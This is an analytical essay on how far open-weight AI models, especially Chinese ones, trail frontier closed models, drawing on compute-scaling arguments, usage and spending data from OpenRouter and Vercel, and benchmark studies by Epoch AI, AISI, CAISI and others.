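Once an open model can do a task well enough, many customers would rather use it and pay less, so a leader that wants to keep its revenue growing has to find valuable tasks that followers' models can't do yet. Lambert expects followers to stay close in coding, where there is plenty of public data and a computer can check the answers. Law, accounting and healthcare should be harder for them, because the useful data is mostly private.

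### What would have to stay constant

The lag will stay the same only if several other things do, most obviously the compute gap. Ho guesses, without much confidence, that the compute gap hasn't changed much so far and that this is why the capability gap has held steady. Ho doubts that China will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, and says the compute gap could widen as American companies build huge data centres and export controls hold China back.

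In the worked example, each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds only about 2.2 months to the lag. A steady 12-month lag would require the leader to have 41 times the follower's compute, and a 24-month lag would require nearly 1,700 times. Chips alone therefore can't justify Anthropic's forecast of a 12- to 24-month lead. Followers would also have to lose access to the leaders' methods and outputs, or the leaders would have to improve their methods much faster than followers could copy them.

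Leaders can try to keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and they expected such secrecy to widen the gap. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which models how new records arrive in many fields, gives a reason. Competitors who can't see the best solution can't improve it in small steps, so they have to wait for rarer leaps. That is plausible, but the leading labs have been secretive for more than three years and followers are still only months behind. Selling access to a model reveals a lot about what it can do, even when the developer publishes nothing.

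Followers also need continued funding. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, and thought their models would start to suffer three to nine months later. He also worried that closed labs could train on feedback from the many people who use their products for real work. For these reasons, he expected the American labs to draw clearly ahead.

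Then, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lambert cut the estimated gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and said an outright Chinese lead had become more likely. By December, Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put the best Chinese open models 4–6 months behind and said American open models had, until recently, been 8 or 9 months behind. Lambert had expected the lag to change a lot, first in one direction and then in the other, but it has mostly stayed within a few months of where it was. That supports the idea of perpetual catch-up, but it also suggests that even close observers don't fully understand what determines the lag.

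### Whether a new method could put a follower ahead

Followers seem to get closest to the leaders just after the field changes its methods. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, soon after reasoning models arrived. Amodei's point that the technique was new and still cheap would explain this, because a big budget matters less than speed when nobody has spent much on a method yet. DeepSeek moved faster than many American companies, though it was still following OpenAI, which had invented the method.

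To take the lead, a follower would have to make the breakthrough itself. Ho thinks inventions worth a tenfold difference in compute are rare. Lambert suggests that a follower might take the lead by, for example, cutting training costs a hundredfold or finding a way for labs to merge and share specialised parts of their models. Lambert thinks such a discovery is most likely to happen in China, because its labs share so much.

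Kimi K3 came close to the frontier. It ranked first for building websites' visible front ends and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot says K3's new design and training recipes made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2. Cloutier and colleagues say K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, although they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

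K3 is hard to explain if compute decides how labs rank. In July, Interconnects ranked Moonshot third in the world, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, even though Google and Meta own far more chips than Moonshot could buy. The Decoder reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said an extremely talented small team had made up for much of the chip shortage, and that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The worked example assumes that both labs are equally skilled, but a follower with better researchers can beat a careless leader. So far, the claim that a follower "never leads" has held only against whichever American lab is doing best.

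A follower would find it harder to keep a lead than to take one. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a follower with 10 finds a method that makes each unit as useful as 30. The follower now has the equivalent of 300 units. Once the leader copies the method, it has the equivalent of 3,000 and is ten times ahead again. If the story about Anthropic and o1 is right, a strong lab might need only weeks to work out such a method, plus a few months to train a model with it. The follower could gain some time by keeping the method secret, but an open-weight developer reveals much of its model's design when it releases the model.

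## The view that the lead shrinks or stops mattering

An internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" leaked in 2023. A moat, in business, is an advantage that keeps competitors out. The memo warned that open models had been "quietly eating our lunch" while the closed-model companies competed with one another (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

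People who still expect the lead to shrink or stop mattering make two arguments. One is that each increase in compute improves models less than the last, so the leaders' advantage shrinks even if they keep all their chips. The other is that a model slightly behind the best, and much cheaper, is good enough for most work. Either argument could be true without the other, even if rivals get no more chips.

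### Why extra compute buys less and less

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its average error at this is called the loss. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible error, falls as a small power of compute:

reducible error = A × compute^(−α)

Here A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly extra compute pays off.

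Suppose the exponent is 0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then has 10^0.05 = 1.12 times the leader's reducible error. The follower's error stays 12% higher as long as the ratio between their stocks of compute stays the same, but the absolute difference shrinks as both labs add compute. If the leader's reducible error is 100 units, the follower's is 112. Once both labs have increased their effective compute about a millionfold, the errors are 50 and 56, and the difference has halved from 12 units to 6. At the 41-fold yearly growth in the earlier worked example, that would take 3.7 years.

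The follower stays 7.4 months behind, as in the earlier example, whatever the exponent. Each month of progress removes less error than the month before. Diminishing returns can therefore shrink the gap in scores, if the score is an error rate, but they don't help a follower reach any given level sooner.

### A follower that never spends more

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) apply this reasoning to a much more unequal case. Their "meek" follower never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. The leader also starts at $1,000 but increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. For both, better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better methods get 2.8 times as much from each unit of compute. The exponent, 0.155, comes from the research behind the Chinchilla training recipe.

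Their formula gives these results:

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's reducible error | Follower's reducible error | Difference | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | None |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The meek inherit the earth in the sense that the difference in error peaks after a little over three years and then falls, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much as the follower by year 10. But in the same table, the follower's lag keeps growing by almost half a year every year. The leader is therefore pulling away on the measure that shows how long a new capability will stay in a few hands.

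The timing also depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the difference peaks after about 10 years instead of three. A larger exponent makes the leader's advantage bigger but shorter-lived. At 0.155, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute has 43% more reducible error.

People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than people who want to train one. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times larger, which under the Chinchilla recipe takes 100 times as much compute to train. *Meek Models* assumes that running costs fall ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can eventually run the best model there is, as long as someone builds it and makes it available.

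The evidence from real models fits the argument about running costs better than the one about training. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on a general knowledge test had converged remarkably. But when they used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing. Converging scores are also weak evidence when a test has a maximum score, because the leading model may already have reached it.

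A bigger problem is that the formula describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. The returns diminish because there is only so much to learn from that text. Post-training, which now takes most of the labs' compute, can teach models things that no human text contains. *Meek Models* acknowledges that its conclusion may not hold for post-training. The conclusion also may not hold in direct contests, where a competitor can look for situations its opponent handles badly.

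### When a small difference in error is a large difference in ability

The usual reply is that small differences in error rate add up over a long task. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right and is equally likely to fail at each one. If the leader fails at 1% of steps, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. A follower with a 12% higher error rate has an even chance at 61 steps. If both error rates halve, these lengths rise to 138 and 123 steps. The gap in task length roughly doubles, from 8 steps to 15, even though the gap in error rates has halved.

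Real differences are probably larger. METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long they take people, found that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months. On that trend, a follower 7.4 months behind can complete tasks only about half as long as the leader can.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out when the choice of measure determines whether a lead lasts. Three of them also wrote *Meek Models*, and the new paper considerably limits that paper's claim. It considers two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and calls a measure "meek" if the gap between them on that measure eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't.

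Any measure with a maximum is meek, meaning the gap between leader and follower eventually closes. A test score can't exceed 100%, so the leader's score levels off near the maximum and the follower's catches up. A measure with no maximum is usually mighty. Assuming it behaves smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. Going from a million units of compute to a trillion doubles the logarithm but adds only 0.69 to the logarithm of the logarithm.

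Scores on scales that combine many benchmarks, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. A lab that always has a tenth of the leader's compute therefore stays the same number of points behind, and the gap widens if that fraction falls.

The same ability can often be measured both ways. A model that gets 99.9% of answers right scores less than one percentage point higher than one that gets 99% right, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. That difference hardly matters to someone sorting customer emails, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs thousands of correct steps in a row.

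Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a follower that keeps its training budget at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, while the leader keeps spending more. Under their formula, the difference in success rates on tasks that take a person an hour peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to about 3 points by early 2033. Over the same period, the difference in the longest task each can complete keeps growing. By 2033, the leader has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person about seven working years, while the follower has the same chance on one that would take less than two weeks. These are stylised estimates, not forecasts, and they rely on a strong assumption of seven years of smooth exponential growth. But both measures come from a single trend, so differences in the data don't explain why one gap shrinks while the other grows.

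In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a better engine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat people. It still matters a great deal to someone who wants to beat other engines, and a military or a hacking group may likewise be competing against other AI systems. In contests that reward only the winner, even a tiny lead could be worth having.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if ability, measured in the terms people care about, has a ceiling, export controls can only delay a rival, provided the rival's chips and methods keep improving. If there is no ceiling, the controls could preserve a gap indefinitely. Both papers also assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, so even the gaps that do close would take longer to close if labs kept their methods secret.

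Diminishing returns give good reason to expect the leaders' advantage to disappear one task at a time, as followers become nearly perfect at tasks the leaders mastered earlier, but they don't show that it will disappear in general. How much these losses matter depends on how many of the tasks people care about have a ceiling, which depends partly on what customers want.

### Cheaper and good enough

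A given level of capability gets cheaper quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose three- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. On a hard science test, open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, and closed models did best at high prices.

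*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that open models are also 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. One reason is competition, since any company with suitable chips can serve an open model. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and says this saves it millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

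In mid-2025, though, few customers were doing the same. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average and scored only about 10% better on key benchmarks, and open models caught up with each new closed model within three to six months. Even so, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and, MIT Sloan reports, accounted for nearly 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025.

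Many customers were paying more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. Nagle and Yue calculate that moving those customers to the better, cheaper model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They suggest that customers didn't switch because of habit, trust in familiar brands, the trouble of switching or a reluctance to use foreign models. (Frank Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.) The customers may instead have been right to prefer the closed models, because a model can score well on a benchmark and still be unreliable on long tasks. Benchmarks with a maximum score hide that kind of difference.

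### How the market has changed since

Open models have gained a lot of ground in the year since. Walker (2026), in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, reports that by the autumn of 2026 they carried about 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took 26% of the spending. Closed models' share had therefore fallen from 96% to 74% in about a year. (Peter Walker is OpenRouter's head of insights, and OpenRouter benefits when customers shop around.)

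Vercel, which runs a similar service for software developers, saw an even faster shift. Its July figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), its August figures from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and its September figures from Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
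|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| OpenRouter, autumn 2026 | About 60% | 26% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | About 23% |

Vercel estimates spending by valuing every request at the developer's list price. It counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it may miss some use of open models.

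A model's low share of spending partly reflects its low price. If half of all work moved to models that cost a sixth as much, those models would still receive only 14% of spending. The spending figures therefore understate how much work has moved.

Some of the recent growth in open models seems to reflect quality as well as price. Until June, open models on Vercel were gaining tokens but hardly any revenue. In July their share of spending more than doubled, and Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the increase. Customers bought the two companies' newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, even though they cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel describes them as the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do.

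### What usage can and cannot show

A large share of tokens doesn't mean a model is nearly as capable as the best. Tokens measure how much text a model processes, and much of that text is repeated. Software agents (programs that use a model to do a task in many steps) resend the same long background text at every step, so a single job can use an enormous number of tokens. By late September 2026, agents accounted for about 131 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, compared with 18 trillion from human users. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about 12 times as many tokens per request as an earlier Kimi model, which raised the company's share of the traffic without requiring more customers.

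Spending is a better guide to what customers value, because it shows how much they will pay for a better model. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel while processing 30% of the tokens. In coding, it received more than four-fifths of the spending, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. Switching models on Vercel means changing one line of code, so habit and inconvenience can't easily explain why so many customers paid so much more. The simplest explanation is that they thought the difference in quality was worth the higher price for some work. Still, spending reflects what buyers believe about the models, which may differ from what the models can do.

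Both services are also unrepresentative of the wider market. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, and Nagle points out that it attracts people who are already willing to use open models. Large companies that buy AI through the big cloud providers still strongly preferred premium models in early 2026, according to the data firm YipitData. On the other hand, neither service's data includes open models that companies run on their own machines, and nobody has a good estimate of how much those are used.

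Among the general public, American products remain well ahead. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that put US models' share of AI app downloads at 81% in the third quarter of 2026. The same article cites a tracker that put Chinese labs' share of tokens on OpenRouter at 73% in early December. The two figures are compatible because programmers choosing a cheap model for an automated task have different needs from people choosing a chatbot for their phone.

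### Whether cheap rivals hurt the leaders

Cheap rivals haven't yet cost the leaders the revenue that pays for their chips. In January 2025, OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week at an average of $0.77 per million, or roughly $0.4 million a week. By late September 2026, it was processing 164 trillion a week at $0.14 per million, or about $23 million. Closed models accounted for 74% of that spending, or $17 million, so their developers' sales on OpenRouter grew roughly fortyfold while they lost much of their share.

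Growth like this can't continue forever, and a shrinking share will hurt the leaders more once growth slows. But the leaders also sell cheaper models, so customers who want one that is "good enough" can stay with the same lab. When customers on Vercel cut back on Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 in August, more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to any other model, at about half the price per token. Anthropic's share of total spending barely changed, at 64%.

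There is also still demand for the best model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became available on Vercel on September 3, at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. TechCentral.ie reports that two days later it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models.

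## How large the gap is and whether it is growing

Many customers pay more for the best closed models, but their spending doesn't measure how much better those models are. Researchers measure the gap by giving open and closed models the same tests. Most of their 2026 estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the frontier, though a few are as low as two months or as high as ten. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

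### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, usually stays informative for only a few months or years before the best models get nearly everything right. A test that was useful in 2023 is therefore of little use for measuring the models of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on a single scale. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test.

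CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a simple method of the same kind. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.) The chance that a model succeeds at a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

CAISI fitted a formula to 35 models' results on 15 benchmarks. Under this formula, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI scaled its chart so that 400 extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate on a task to 91%.

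ECI points have no meaning on their own, but equal differences should represent equal amounts of progress anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR. If that still holds, the 8-point gap Epoch AI found in early 2026 means the leaders can complete tasks about three times as long as the best open models can.

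### Why Epoch AI's answer is four months or six

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that model, and counted the time since then.

The result depends a lot on how "significantly" is defined. A model's ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale many times, each time from a new random sample of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if the closed model is probably better.

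Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026 with an estimated score of 151.6, which is 1.9 points below the estimate of 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But the error range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it probably scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in more than 5% of the recalculations, enough to count as having caught up.

If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. This is probably closer to what most people mean by catching up, and the frontier's own progress supports the longer estimate. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That is about one point a month, half the rate that a four-month lag would imply.

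In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

### Hacking tests and long tasks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

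AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, at four levels from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models did worse in long simulated attacks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its average result matched that of Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

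AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Still, we would expect this result if small differences in error rate add up over many steps.

The comparison would look different if AISI had spent the same amount on each model. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

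CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, as AISI had on short tasks. But it found that GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got a shorter lag from the Intelligence Index, a combined score that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes. Five comparisons of the same model therefore gave four different lags:

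| Measured by | Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | 15 benchmarks in several fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

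In October 2026, Epoch AI put open models 6 to 7 months behind on its own index of hacking ability. The newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that index. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so its estimate doesn't show that the lag in hacking grew over the summer. Open models were also about seven months behind at working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

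### Training towards public tests

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, and get a score that overstates what the model can do. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers try harder to raise their public scores.

A comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks gives the clearest measure of the gap. It uses a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model crosses each one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1.

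CAISI found a similar pattern when it compared five models, including GLM-5.2, on public and private tests. On three public sets of school mathematics contest problems, all five scored between 95% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

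The mathematics contests are also too easy to separate these models, so they would not show a real difference even if nobody had trained on them. A better comparison for PortBench is SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test hard enough that no model in the group scored above 90%. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. That is consistent with training towards the public test, though PortBench may also just be harder.

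Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the models' developers, but these companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two tests. Some "private" benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the eight, which could have made closed models look further ahead than they were. But these problems would have to be severe to explain a lag nearly twice as long.

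### Mozilla's case for a closing gap

When Mozilla published the first edition of its *State of Open Source AI* report in July 2026, it announced that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and that the gap had narrowed to 3%. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy.

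The figures behind that claim are less dramatic. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla put the average gap between open and closed models across leading benchmarks at 8 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 points in August 2024 and close to zero in February 2025, after R1 was released. Over more than a year since then, the gap had grown back to 3.3 points. These gaps are in percentage scores, so they shrink automatically as all models get close to 100%.

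The September edition uses a better measure, with trend lines that Mozilla fitted to METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones on these trend lines, and closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year.

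This estimate is shorter than the lag on private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison, even though those tests included METR's tasks. The difference may come from the method, because a fitted line smooths over delays that a direct comparison of two models would count in full.

Forecasts from such trend lines have a poor record. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published by the AI vendor Doubleword in June 2026, extended the Intelligence Index trend to the day the gap would reach zero. On that day, the best open model was still 93 days behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). There was already reason to doubt the forecast in Doubleword's own data, where the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most other tests had grown and the average over 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five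 months.

### Two verdicts on Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and reports on it in late 2026 seemed to contradict each other. Raschka found that it was 64 days behind the frontier on the day Moonshot released its weights. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The article suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both reports used data from Artificial Analysis.

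Much of the conflict arises because some figures measure the lag and others the score gap. Raschka's 64-day lag compares K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its level, released at the start of September. The figures of 47 and 65 compare it with the best closed model available in late November, Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro is also well behind that model in Raschka's data, with 337 points to 368.

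The two articles also used different indexes. Raschka used the Progress Index, which covers models since 2022. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on all of the company's tests, made with the same family of methods as CAISI's estimate. The other article used the Intelligence Index, which averages scores on a small set of current tests that Artificial Analysis replaces as models improve.

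Artificial Analysis had released v5 of its Intelligence Index on October 28, a few weeks before the Tom's Hardware article. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of v5's weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests, including simulated office projects that last several weeks and changes to real open-source software. On the previous version, the best open model had been 3 points behind the leader. On v5, K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

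Only about 6 points of the 18-point gap that Tom's Hardware reported reflect a change in the models. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5's score by 7 points, while K3.1 Pro's score rose by one. Of the other 12 points, about 3 already existed on the old tests, and the switch to new tests added 9.

The new tests may well be better, since it is harder to train towards a private test. K3.1 Pro's results on them were very uneven. It scored 37% on a set of hard academic questions, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%, but it beat every other model on a test of command-line work.

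Comparing scores across versions of the Artificial Analysis index can be misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 65 in June and 60 in July, and the model scored 50 in September, according to a repost by The Code. Kimi K3 fell from 57 in July to 44 in September. The gap between the two models therefore doubled from 3 points to 6, although neither had necessarily changed. Comparing K3's July score of 57 with K3.1 Pro's 47 would even make Moonshot's newer model look worse.

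The Intelligence Index also can't yet show how many months K3.1 Pro is behind, because few older models have a v5 score. At the start of November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's online gallery had one.

The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a guess about the future lag, based on tighter US chip rules and better defences against distillation. The article also cites shorter estimates of the current lag. Mozilla estimated three to six months in September, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The Epoch AI estimate appears to be the October result on hacking.

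### What "matched" means when the frontier moves in jumps

Raschka's result shows that K3.1 Pro outscored every closed model released before September, but not that it was as good as Fable 5.1. The method measures an open model's lag from the first closed model that equalled or exceeded its score. If the best closed model in August had 330 points and Fable 5.1 had 345 (both numbers are invented), an open model would get the same lag whether it scored 331 or 345.

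The measured lag also depends on the dates used. Raschka counts from November 4, when the weights became public, but Artificial Analysis had already tested the model by October 28, which would make the lag at most 57 days. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Measuring only on release days therefore shows followers' lag at its smallest. Suppose a new open model comes out every three months and is always two months behind on its first day. The lag then grows to five months just before the next release, and averages three and a half. Epoch AI's daily average includes the time between releases. Raschka's release-day figures leave it out, as do yaroslavvb's, which cover only the 23 open models, out of 324, that set a new record for open models.

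All these methods measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 hadn't matched either model, so AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't measure how long those two leads would last. If the leaders did pull away, the measured lag would increase only after a delay.

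### Models that few people can use

CAISI's results show that the gap can be larger when it includes models that labs hold back and may be using in their own research. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, scored 57%, the best public model in the comparison scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GLM-5.2's gap was 36 points with Mythos Preview included and 19 without it.

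The best open models are also too big for many people to run themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model in Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. The short lags therefore apply to companies and governments that have a lot of hardware or pay someone else to run the model, while someone with a single graphics chip may be closer to a year behind.

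Part of the leaders' advantage, however, is available only to customers willing to pay for it. The leading scores usually come from a model's most expensive setting, in which it reasons for longest. ITHome reports that Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index at its highest setting than at its lowest, but costs about $10 per task instead of about $1. At the cheapest setting it would score about 35, well below K3.1 Pro's 46.

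Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, so they measure China's lag only while China's best models are open. In the spring of 2026 they were, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6 on the ECI. American open models are further behind than Chinese ones. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days after a closed model had reached the same level, which puts it about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

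### What has happened to the gap over time

Estimates made with different methods say little about the trend, so the useful comparisons are between earlier and later results from the same source.

| Source | Tests | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
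| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Doubleword | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
| Raschka | Progress Index | 71 days (Llama 3.1), 130 days (R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The lag shrank in two of these series, grew slightly in one and showed no clear trend in the other two. In the 17-benchmark comparison, which isn't in the table, the lag grew after January 2025 on both public and private tests.

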